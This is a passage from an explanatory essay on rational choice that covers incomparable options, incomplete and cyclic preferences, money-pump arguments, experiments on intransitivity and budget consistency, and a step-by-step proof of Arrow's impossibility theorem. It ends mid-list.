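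John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague, like "bald". Suppose law and music were definitely incomparable over some range of law salaries, and the range had blurred edges. Near the upper edge, it would be false that music was better but not quite false that law was better. Broome argues that law would then be better, because it would have the stronger claim to be. Incomparability would therefore stop at an exact dollar, which he finds hard to believe. He concludes that throughout the range there is no definite fact about which career is better. His critics deny that an option is better just because it has the stronger claim.

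The dispute affects the money-pump argument for transitivity. On Raz's and Chang's views, a person whose preferences follow the value of the options has incomplete preferences. On Broome's view, her preferences may be complete, but it is indeterminate which complete ranking they form. Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. It might survive, he argues, if they may be indeterminate but not incomplete.

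None of the three readings makes the woman's choice irrational. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness. They conclude that such arguments need not raise a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the preferences are complete. If the woman's preferences were complete, she would have to be indifferent between the two careers, since she prefers neither. She would then be indifferent between the clarinet and each of two law jobs while preferring one of those jobs to the other, which would violate transitivity.

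### Using several utility functions at once

In 1962, Robert Aumann studied utility theory without completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options, if only as equal. He called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms, and *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes that remark in support of dropping it. Aumann showed that if a person's preferences meet the other conditions, there is a utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever she prefers A to B. But the function also assigns numbers to options she can't rank, so it appears to rank them for her.

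Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. They showed that if a person's preferences satisfy independence, transitivity and a form of continuity, there is a set such that she considers A at least as good as B exactly when every function in it gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. She prefers A to B only if at least one of the functions also gives A a higher expected utility. When two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, her ranking has a gap.

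Two functions are enough for the woman choosing a career. Suppose she is sure that enjoyment is worth some loss of pay, but unsure how much. In one function, a point of enjoyment is worth $20,000 a year, and in the other it is worth $5,000. If pay is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, the first function is pay plus twice the enjoyment score, and the second is twice the pay plus the enjoyment score.

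| Career | Enjoyment | Utility at $20,000 a point | Utility at $5,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, $80,000 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Law, $90,000 | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Law, $130,000 | 4 | 21 | 30 |
| Clarinet, $20,000 | 9 | 20 | 13 |
| Teaching music, $50,000 | 7 | 19 | 17 |

The two functions rank the clarinet and law on $80,000 differently, and a raise to $90,000 does not change that. At $130,000 both rank law higher, so she can rank the two. Her preferences cannot form a cycle, because if every function ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, every function ranks A at least as high as C.

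Gambles raise a further problem. Suppose a coin toss would give her law on $80,000 or the clarinet. The toss has expected utilities of 18 and 16.5 on the two functions, and teaching has 19 and 17, so both functions favour teaching. But she doesn't prefer teaching to law or to the clarinet, and the toss is certain to give her one of them. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a principle that rules out this pattern. If someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options.

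Another puzzle arises when she must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her law on $80,000 on heads and the clarinet on tails. The second gives her the clarinet with an extra $10,000 on heads and law on $90,000 on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between the two prizes. Yet the second toss offers the same careers with the same chances and better pay. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), argue that she must prefer the second toss, and that her lack of preference between the prizes doesn't justify failing to do so. Both functions in the table also rank the second toss higher.

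A person with gaps in their preferences still needs a theory of risk, and theorists disagree about which one. A set of utility functions also cannot represent someone whose preferences contain both gaps and cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found both in experimental data and notes that no one has yet tested a model that allows for them together.

### Do gaps lead to losses?

Several writers on AI have argued that "coherence theorems" show that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to make dominated choices, which leave it with something worse than it could have had. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the classical coherence theorem, and supports it with the observation that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. That observation does not apply to an agent whose preferences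 merely have gaps.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows what these writers claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and is not about losses. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. "Dutch book" arguments show that people with certain beliefs will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated choices, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. One can easily prove that an agent who puts a price on every swap must avoid cycles if no one can money-pump it, but such an agent has no gaps in its preferences to begin with.

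An argument against gaps must therefore describe the loss they cause. Suppose the woman has the law job at $90,000 a year. Her preferences permit her to swap it for the clarinet, and then to swap the clarinet for the law job at $80,000. If she makes both swaps, she ends up back in law earning $10,000 a year less.

Thornley answers that nothing forced her to make both swaps. She can avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up law on $90,000, so she refuses law on $80,000 and keeps the clarinet. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer law on $80,000 to the clarinet.

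Thornley argues that the policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. She would not give up an option if everything she could get afterwards were worse, so at least one later option is no worse, and the policy lets her take it. She also cannot prefer a forbidden option to all the permitted ones. If she did, the permitted ones would be worse than the forbidden one, which is worse than what she gave up. By transitivity, everything on offer would then be worse than what she gave up, so she would not have given it up. The tenant in flat A, by contrast, can refuse the landlord's last offer only by turning down a flat she prefers.

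Gustafsson tries to close this escape with a pump that forces the woman to lose. It starts with her in the law job on $90,000, and offers her the following in turn, with the dealings ending as soon as she accepts:

- law on $85,000;
- law on $80,000;
- the clarinet on $20,000;
- a final choice between keeping law on $90,000 and taking the clarinet on $15,000.

Gustafsson argues that she should not go on to a later choice that might leave her worse off and cannot leave her better off. She would therefore accept the clarinet on $20,000, because refusing it might leave her with the clarinet on $15,000, and she does not prefer keeping law to the clarinet on $20,000. The second offer is then a choice between law on $80,000 and the clarinet on $20,000, and she might take either. If she refused the first offer, law on $85,000, she might end up with law on $80,000 and could not get anything she prefers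 to law on $85,000. She therefore accepts the first offer, although she could have kept law on $90,000.

With Thornley's policy she can refuse every offer and keep her job, because once she has turned down the clarinet job at $20,000 she will not take it at $15,000. Gustafsson objects to a similar policy. At the final choice, the better-paid clarinet job is no longer available and she has no preference between the two remaining options, so he finds it hard to see why taking the clarinet job would be irrational. He used the same principle against the resolute tenant, but his objection depends on it more here. The tenant needs a reason to act against what she wants, while the woman only needs a way to choose between options when she wants neither more than the other. Consistency with her past choices seems as good a way as any, and it saves her $5,000 a year. Gustafsson's argument for completeness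 also uses ten premises, and a defender of gaps might reject any of them.

A different reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences would gain by closing them. In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza, with each able to veto any change of topping. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because Wentworth vetoes the first change and Lorell vetoes the second. They could do better by agreeing in advance to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, and some of their mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. They then behave as though they had a complete ranking together, and they conclude that any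 system with gaps of this sort has a reason to complete its preferences.

Thornley replies in a comment on their post that the loss comes from the veto rule, which is applied to one trade at a time. An agent that looks ahead can compare whole sequences of trades and rule out any sequence that is worse than another on some of the agent's utility functions and better on none. It would go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without having to rank anchovy. An agent that can't look ahead won't know that it missed the pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might have a reason to give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, but the agent itself would not share that reason.

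Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes the idea of looking ahead precise. It states a rule for choosing among plans and derives conditions under which an agent with gaps in its ranking never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. One objection in the discussion of his post is that the gaps vanish in practice, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if its ranking were complete. Petersen answers that the gap can show up again in the next choice. Offered law at $80,000, law at $90,000 and the clarinet, the agent might take the clarinet today and law at $90,000 tomorrow, but it will never take law at $80,000. A fixed preference between the clarinet and the better law job can't explain this, and indifference between them doesn't explain why a raise fails to settle the choice in favor of law.

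Thornley concedes that the agent may have no reason to keep its gaps either. If it came to prefer law to the clarinet, it would choose law, and its present preferences give it no reason to object. Gaps may therefore disappear over time through drift or outside pressure, but not because they leave the agent worse off.

There is thus a good argument that rational preferences have no cycles, but the argument that they have no gaps depends on a disputed view about whether past choices can matter. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they depend on his case against gaps. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a requirement that is weaker than transitivity and does not assume completeness. It allows a person to prefer A to B and B to C while having no view on how A compares with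 C, even though this violates transitivity. It does not allow her to hold that A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, while preferring C to A. Bradley proves that preferences meet this requirement exactly when his rule for rational choice always leaves her at least one option to choose.

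## How consistent are people's actual choices?

The money pump is an argument about how people ought to choose, and it doesn't show how often their preferences form cycles. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on this since the 1950s, and they still disagree about what the results mean.

### Ignoring small differences

The psychologist Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares far more about intelligence than about experience, but she knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. She therefore treats two applicants as equally bright if their IQs differ by three points or less, and picks the more experienced one. If the gap is wider, she picks the brighter one. With figures filled in, Tversky's three applicants look like this:

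| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z because the IQs in each pair are only three points apart, so she chooses the more experienced applicant. But X and Z are six points apart, so she picks Z, who has the higher IQ, over X. Her threshold for IQ differences causes this cycle. If she counted every difference, intelligence would have lexical priority and she would rank the applicants Z, Y, X.

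Tversky showed that a person's choices can form cycles even when she ignores nothing. Scoring each option separately rules out cycles, but it is often easier to compare options one attribute at a time, judge how big an advantage each has, and add up the advantages. A person buying a house may do this with price, location and style. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method avoids cycles only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size, in which case it gives the same answers as scoring each option separately. A buyer who gives large differences more than proportionate weight will have a cycle somewhere among the possible houses.

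To see whether people choose this way, Tversky designed five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. With each later gamble, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed each chance as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

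Tversky gave eighteen Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and invited only the eight who showed roughly this pattern to the main experiment, where they chose between every pair of gambles twenty times over five weeks. One student chose the gamble with the bigger prize 75% to 85% of the time when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By that definition, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and he judged the result statistically significant for five of them. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

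### Why changeable choices need not be cyclic

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates a serious objection to Tversky's definition of preference with a story about a student and his adviser. They meet three times a week, and each time the student offers her two of three meeting places: the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is transitive every day even though her choices form a cycle when added up.

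Transitive rankings that change over time still can't produce every pattern of choices. Suppose someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time. Both must hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold she also ranks A above C. In general, if P(A, B) is the proportion of the time she chooses A over B,

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

The student who took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time broke this rule. He chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time, and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time, so he should have chosen $5.00 over $4.00 at least 30% of the time. But he faced each pair only twenty times, so he chose the $5.00 gamble three times when the rule required at least six. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce departures as large as his about a third of the time. Six of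 Tversky's eight students broke the rule to some extent, but only one by a statistically significant margin.

Regenwetter and colleagues also applied the test to 107 data sets that other researchers had collected from groups of people, and found significant violations in four, no more than chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, this time without screening anyone. Each student made 818 choices among gambles from three sets, one of which was an updated version of Tversky's. Only one student violated the rule significantly, on two of the three sets.

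On this account, people rarely have cyclic preferences, but they may not have a fixed ranking either. The adviser has a fixed ranking once we describe her options as "a short walk" and "a long walk". But a student whose ranking of the same five gambles changes from one trial to the next, for no reason he could name, has a utility function at each moment but not the same one throughout.

The test can also miss cycles. If half the members of a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the reverse cycle, the group will split evenly on every pair and pass, although every member has cyclic preferences. Checking whether the same person gives the same cycle twice is more informative. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, put each pair of Tversky's gambles to 417 students on two occasions. For three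 of the gambles, five students repeated the cycle Tversky's rule predicts, five repeated its reverse, and 220 repeated the ranking by chance of winning. When the prizes were multiplied by 100 for another 327 students, only two repeated a cycle. These students saw the chances as numbers. In a further experiment that showed the chances as pie charts without numbers, cycles were slightly more common but still rare.

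### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Tversky's gambles may simply have been the wrong ones. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed new lotteries from a mathematical puzzle about three investments:

- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- B pays $3 million for certain.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

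Investment A does better than B with probability 2/3, and B does better than C with probability 2/3. C does better than A with probability 5/9, since this happens if C pays $5 million, or if C pays $2 million and A pays $1 million. A manager who earns a bonus for picking the better performer of any two investments should therefore choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The experimenters did not offer such a bonus. They let 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick choose between ordinary lotteries of a similar shape, and paid each of them according to one of their choices. There were ten new sets of three lotteries and an eleventh set of a more familiar type for comparison, and the students went through all the pairs twice. The set that produced the most cycles was:

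- X, which pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise;
- Y, which pays £10 for certain;
- Z, which pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

Cycles made up 59% of the responses to this set, 26.5% of the responses to the ten new sets together, and 6% of the responses to the comparison set. In three of the new sets, a cycle was the most common of the eight possible patterns. If people only switched at random between transitive rankings, as the adviser seemed to do, cycles could make up at most 8/27 (about 30%) of the responses to any set.

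The typical student preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Picking the lottery more likely to win in each pair would produce the opposite cycle, so the puzzle was useful for finding the lotteries but does not explain the students' choices.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, asked how many of these cycles were errors. His model assumes that each student has a true preference about each pair and sometimes misreports it. He estimates the error rate from how often students contradict themselves on the same pair. If the rate is 20%, 32% of students will give different answers on the two occasions (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). After allowing for error, he found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the eleven sets. He estimated that 51% of the students truly had the cyclic preferences on X, Y and Z, and that an average of 18% had this cycle across all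 the sets. Butler, in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020), replied that these results generally support the original findings.

Between the two rounds of paired choices, the students ranked X, Y and Z together in each set, and some of the cycles then disappeared. Birnbaum notes that 33 students showed the common cycle before this task but not afterwards, although eight of them switched to the reverse cycle. Only 13 showed the common cycle afterwards but not before. The students had chosen Z over Y, the certain £10, in 129 of 200 paired choices, but in 97 of those cases they ranked Z below the £10 when X was also on the screen. Many of them seem to have had no settled view of Z.

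### Testing choices against a utility function

Economists also test consistency by looking at how people divide a budget. They assume that whatever someone chooses is at least as good, in her view, as anything else she could have afforded. Suppose a woman has 40 tokens to split between herself and a stranger. In one round, a token is worth three points if she keeps it and one point if she gives it away. She keeps 5 and gives away 35, so she gets 15 points and the stranger gets 35. In another round, the values are swapped, and she keeps 35 and gives away 5, so she gets 35 points and the stranger gets 15.

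In each round, she had enough tokens to buy the outcome she chose in the other, with some left over. If she always prefers more points, each outcome must have a higher utility than the other, which is impossible. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this one, including those that involve a long chain of choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's choices satisfy GARP exactly when they maximise some continuous utility function that increases with every good.

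Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used budgets of this type to test whether generosity fits a utility function. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student in eight or eleven rounds, with points worth ten cents each, and carried out one of the decisions. Only 18 students violated any of the revealed-preference axioms, and for 14 of those a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. Someone choosing at random would have violated at least one axiom 78% of the time with eight budgets and 95% of the time with eleven.

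Forty of the students kept everything, which always passes the test. The other 136 gave something away, and at least 118 of them were perfectly consistent, since there were only 18 violations in total. Twenty-five students always equalised the two payoffs, and eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. Most of the rest made some compromise between these policies. Concern for oneself and concern for someone else can therefore fit into one utility function, at least when both are measured in points. A utility function can also include jealousy. In extra rounds at the last session, 23% of the students showed signs of it, and would reduce their own payoff to reduce the other person's.

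Economics students are more likely than most people to pass such a test. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) gave a budget test to 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at a given exchange rate, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The researchers scored each person by how much their budgets would have to shrink to remove all the contradictions in their choices. A score of 1 means their choices had no contradictions.

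The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. In an earlier experiment with students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954. Choi and colleagues found higher scores among people who were younger, richer or better educated. After allowing for income, education and occupation, they also found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 15% to 19% more household wealth. They concluded that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions.

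But a high score does not guarantee good decisions. Someone who puts every point into the first account in every round gets a perfect score, although the second account is often cheaper and just as likely to pay out. To catch this, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. They also point out that people may handle a hard problem by following a simple rule. Their choices will then be consistent, but the ranking an economist infers from those choices may not be their real one.

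More recent work casts doubt on the idea of one general ability to choose consistently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain with 22 experimental decisions the same people made, similar to those in the Dutch study. People who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket. Another 302 customers made experimental decisions about risk, giving and food, and their consistency scores in the three areas were moderately correlated.

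This may be partly because the test counts any change in what someone wants as a contradiction. Chen and colleagues found that supermarket shoppers' consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. A shopper who buys more meat when her family visits may be no more confused than the adviser who walks to the nearest meeting place.

### Do people want to be consistent?

Someone who breaks an axiom may have made a mistake, or may not accept the axiom. In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants, and their choices again formed cycles. When Tversky showed one student the cycles in his choices, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule that ignores small differences, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose. The student accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it, without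 noticing the conflict.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied such conflicts systematically. They first gave participants a financial incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and 60% endorsed all six standard axioms. Some people might endorse any rule that sounds official, so the study also included six control rules, and 64.5% of participants endorsed none of them. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit the axiom.

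This is good evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but 40% of the participants left out at least one standard axiom. Those who revised their choices had also just read abstract descriptions of the axioms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the few experiments on this question all involve some "education" or "preaching". Some participants may have revised their choices because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

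### Gaps that forced choices hide

These experiments reveal much less about gaps in people's preferences, because most of them required an answer to every question. Butler and Pogrebna started each choice with a slider at "No preference" and made participants move it before continuing. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise forced choice because it makes everyone's preferences look complete. They think it unrealistic to rule out indifference or a lack of preference when gambles involve complicated trade-offs.

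Forced choice can even make a missing preference look like a cycle. If the woman who can't rank law against the clarinet has to choose, she may take the clarinet over a law job paying $90,000 one day, and a law job paying $80,000 over the clarinet the next. Since she also prefers more pay to less, an economist who treats each choice as a preference will think her preferences form a cycle, when she only lacked a preference and had to pick something.

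Letting people answer "no preference" doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may mean that the options are equally good. An experimenter could test for this by adding a small improvement to one option, like the lawyer's raise. But someone choosing carelessly might overlook the improvement, so the experimenter would also have to repeat the question to measure carelessness.

### From tokens to deeper values

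The students who divided tokens consistently show that mixed motives don't have to lead to incoherence, and the Warwick students show that cycles can arise without carelessness. But the stakes in these experiments were a few dollars or pounds, and most of the options differed in only two ways. Kenneth May's 1954 experiment on choosing a marriage partner came closer to what people care about most, though the partners were hypothetical.

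A utility function that fits how someone divides tokens covers only tokens. She may trade her own money against a stranger's at a steady rate and still have no settled view on how to balance her career and her children. The supermarket study gives little reason to assume that a person who is consistent in one area will be consistent in another. Consistent choices also don't show what she values. A student who always splits the points equally may care about fairness, want to look fair, or want to avoid thinking about it, and the same utility function fits all three.

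Cycles are just as hard to interpret. The gambles in Tversky's experiments and in Butler and Pogrebna's offered only money, and presumably every participant wanted more of it. The cycles are therefore evidence about how people compare chances and prizes, but little evidence about whether friendship, knowledge and comfort can fit into one ranking.

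## What does Arrow's theorem say, and why is it true?

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed this in 1785 with an example that needs only three voters and three options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose the group prefers one option to another whenever most of its members do. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

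Any of the three voters could pick her favourite if she were choosing alone, but whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have another. If the group votes first on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow pointed to a recent case in the US Congress, where the options were no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. He asked whether a better method than majority voting would avoid the problem.

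### Arrow's question

Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda had studied particular voting methods and their faults. Arrow, who was still a graduate student, instead listed properties that a method might be expected to have and asked which methods have all of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

Arrow considered aggregation rules. An aggregation rule takes a profile, which lists one ranking for each member of the group, and turns it into a group preference. It must work for every possible profile, since a group usually needs to choose a method before it knows what its members want.

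There are 13 ways to rank three options: six without ties, six with two options tied, and one with all three tied. Three voters can therefore produce 13³, or 2,197, different profiles. A rule assigns a group ranking to each profile. Even if we ignore ties, which leaves 216 profiles, there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ possible rules, so nobody could answer Arrow's question by trying them one by one.

A profile contains only rankings. If voter 1 slightly prefers A to B and A would ruin voter 2, the profile shows only that they disagree. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

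### The five conditions

Arrow's conditions have since settled into a standard form.

Unrestricted domain means the rule gives a result for every possible combination of complete and transitive rankings. A rule that gives a result only when at least two of three voters submit the same ranking fails this condition, because it gives none for Condorcet's voters, who submit three different rankings.

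Social ordering means that the result is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties. Majority voting violates this condition because it produces a cycle from Condorcet's profile.

The Pareto condition is that if every member prefers A to B, the group prefers A to B. Arrow mentions societies that choose by following a religious code. If the code ranks fasting above feasting, and the group follows it even when every member would rather feast, the group violates the condition. Theorists call this version "weak" Pareto because it applies only when every member strictly prefers A to B, and not when even one is indifferent.

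Non-dictatorship requires that there be no member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking violates this condition. So does a rule that copies it but lets voter 2 break the ties, even though voter 2 sometimes affects the result.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the hardest condition to grasp, means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Suppose Condorcet's voters change their rankings from ABC, BCA and CAB to BAC, CAB and BCA. Voter 1 still prefers A to C, and voters 2 and 3 still prefer C to A. Only B's position has changed, so the group must rank A against C just as it did before.

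Arrow's theorem is that if there are at least three options and a finite number of members, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. In other words, any rule that meets the other four has a dictator. (With only two options there is no conflict, because majority voting meets all five.)

Arrow's 1950 paper used two other conditions in place of the Pareto condition. The first is that an option never falls in the group's ranking merely because members come to like it more. The second is that for any two options A and B, there is some profile in which the group prefers A to B. Together with independence, these imply the Pareto condition. If A moves to the top of every member's ranking in that profile, the group must still prefer A to B, and now every member does too. By independence, the group then prefers A to B in every other profile where all the members do. Julian Blau later found errors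 in this first formulation, as *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* recounts, and Arrow corrected them in the 1963 edition of his book.

### Decisive groups

The proof shows that if a committee of any finite size uses a rule that meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship, some member is a dictator.

A group of members is decisive if, for any two options, the committee prefers the first to the second whenever everyone in the group does, no matter what the other members think. The whole committee is decisive by the Pareto condition, and a dictator is a decisive group of one. The proof starts with the whole committee and finds smaller and smaller decisive groups until one person is left. Cato notes that most proofs do this in two steps, showing first that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair, and then that every decisive group of two or more contains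 a smaller decisive group.

### Power over one pair spreads to all pairs

Suppose that in some profile everyone in a group, G, prefers A to B, everyone outside G prefers B to A, and the committee prefers A to B. By independence, the committee will prefer A to B in every profile where the members divide over A and B in this way. This is enough to make G decisive on every pair of options.

Start with A and C. Take any profile in which everyone in G prefers A to C, while the others may rank A and C however they like. Now move B to a new place in each member's ranking, without changing how anyone ranks A against C:

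| Members | New ranking |
|---|---|
| Everyone in G | A, then B, then C |
| Everyone else | B, then A and C in the same order as before |

Unrestricted domain ensures that the rule has a result for this new profile, and the other conditions determine part of that result:

- The committee prefers A to B, because the members divide over A and B as they did in G's victory (independence).
- It prefers B to C, because every member does (Pareto).
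- It therefore prefers A to C (social ordering).

Nobody's ranking of A against C changed when B moved, so by independence the committee also preferred A to C in the profile we started with. All we assumed about that profile was that everyone in G preferred A to C, so the committee prefers A to C whenever everyone in G does.

A similar argument shows that G has power for C over B. Take any profile in which everyone in G prefers C to B, and move A between C and B for members of G and below both for everyone else. The committee prefers C to A because everyone does, and A to B because of G's victory, so it prefers C to B.

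G's victory for A over B has given it power for A over C, where C replaces B, and for C over B, where C replaces A. By the same kind of replacement, power for A over C gives power for B over C, which gives power for B over A. Power for C over B gives power for C over A. G now has power in both directions over all three pairs, including power for A over B even when outsiders don't all oppose G. The same replacements extend G's power to any further options.

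This result is surprisingly strong, because independence by itself would let a rule treat different pairs of options differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people, Peter and Paul. In one pair of options, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and the choice is whether to take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. In another pair, the choice is the same, but Paul is rich and Peter is poor. Paul favours both transfers and Peter opposes both. Independence alone would let the rule approve only the first. But suppose Peter and Paul are the whole committee and the rule also meets the other three conditions. If it approves the first transfer, Paul has prevailed against everyone else, which makes him decisive on every pair. The rule must then approve the second transfer too, and Paul is a dictator.

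### Every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one

Now suppose G is decisive and has at least two members. Divide it into two parts, X and Y, in any way that leaves someone in each. Consider the profile in which the members rank three of the options like this:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

This is Condorcet's profile with groups in place of voters. Everyone in X and Y prefers B to C, and G is decisive, so the committee also prefers B to C. By completeness, the committee either prefers A to C or considers C at least as good as A.

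If the collective ranking puts A above C, it agrees with X and disagrees with everyone else, since only members of X rank A above C. By the previous step, this makes X decisive.

If it considers C at least as good as A, it must prefer B to A, because it prefers B to C. Only members of Y rank B above A, so Y has won against everyone outside it and is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group inside G is decisive. If that group has two or more members, we can divide it again. With a committee of 100 people, we reach a decisive group of one after at most 99 divisions, and that person is a dictator. The rule therefore violates non-dictatorship, which completes the proof.

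Piggins (2017) points out in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that spreading power from pair to pair requires the committee's ranking to be transitive only for strict preferences, while cutting down a decisive group requires transitivity for ties as well. Ties matter in the last table because the committee might rank C and A equal. The argument then has to infer "B is better than A" from "B is better than C" and "C is as good as A".

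The argument also requires the committee to be finite. With infinitely many members, one could keep dividing decisive groups forever without reaching a single person. Bonifacio (2026) notes in *Dictatorial profiles* that an infinite committee need not have a dictator, even if its rule meets the Pareto condition and independence.

### A cycle for every other rule

Condorcet's profile appears in the middle of this proof, but the proof never shows a cycle. A newer proof does, in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* by the economist Massimo D'Antoni (2024). Assuming that nobody's ranking contains ties, D'Antoni takes any rule that has no dictator and meets the Pareto condition and independence, and finds a profile for which the rule produces a cycle.

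With three voters, he can check every remaining rule. Independence lets the rule consider one pair of options at a time, and three voters can divide over a pair in eight ways. The Pareto condition settles the two cases where they all agree. D'Antoni shows that to avoid cycles, the rule must also treat all pairs alike, and must reverse its result if every voter reverses her preference. The six remaining divisions form three sets of opposites, and the rule has one choice to make for each, so there are 2³, or eight, possible rules. That is all that remains of the original 10¹⁶⁸:

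- Three rules copy the ranking of one particular voter.
- One follows the majority.
- One follows the minority whenever the voters disagree.
- Three do the opposite of what one particular voter wants, unless all three agree.

Condorcet's profile produces a cycle under majority rule and the reverse cycle under minority rule. For the rule that contradicts voter 1, suppose the rankings are CBA, BCA and CAB. Everyone prefers C to A, so the group does too. Voter 1 prefers B to A and C to B, but another voter disagrees with her each time, so the group prefers A to B and B to C, which completes a cycle. Similar profiles produce cycles under the rules that contradict voter 2 or voter 3, so only the three dictatorships are left.

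Checking each rule soon becomes impractical, because with six voters there are more than two billion of them. D'Antoni's general argument starts from a group that gets its way against everyone else and contains no smaller group that can. Suppose it has at least two members, and divide it into parts X and Y. Give X the ranking CAB, Y the ranking ABC, and everyone else BCA. The committee then prefers:

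- A to B, because everyone in X and Y does, and together they can win;
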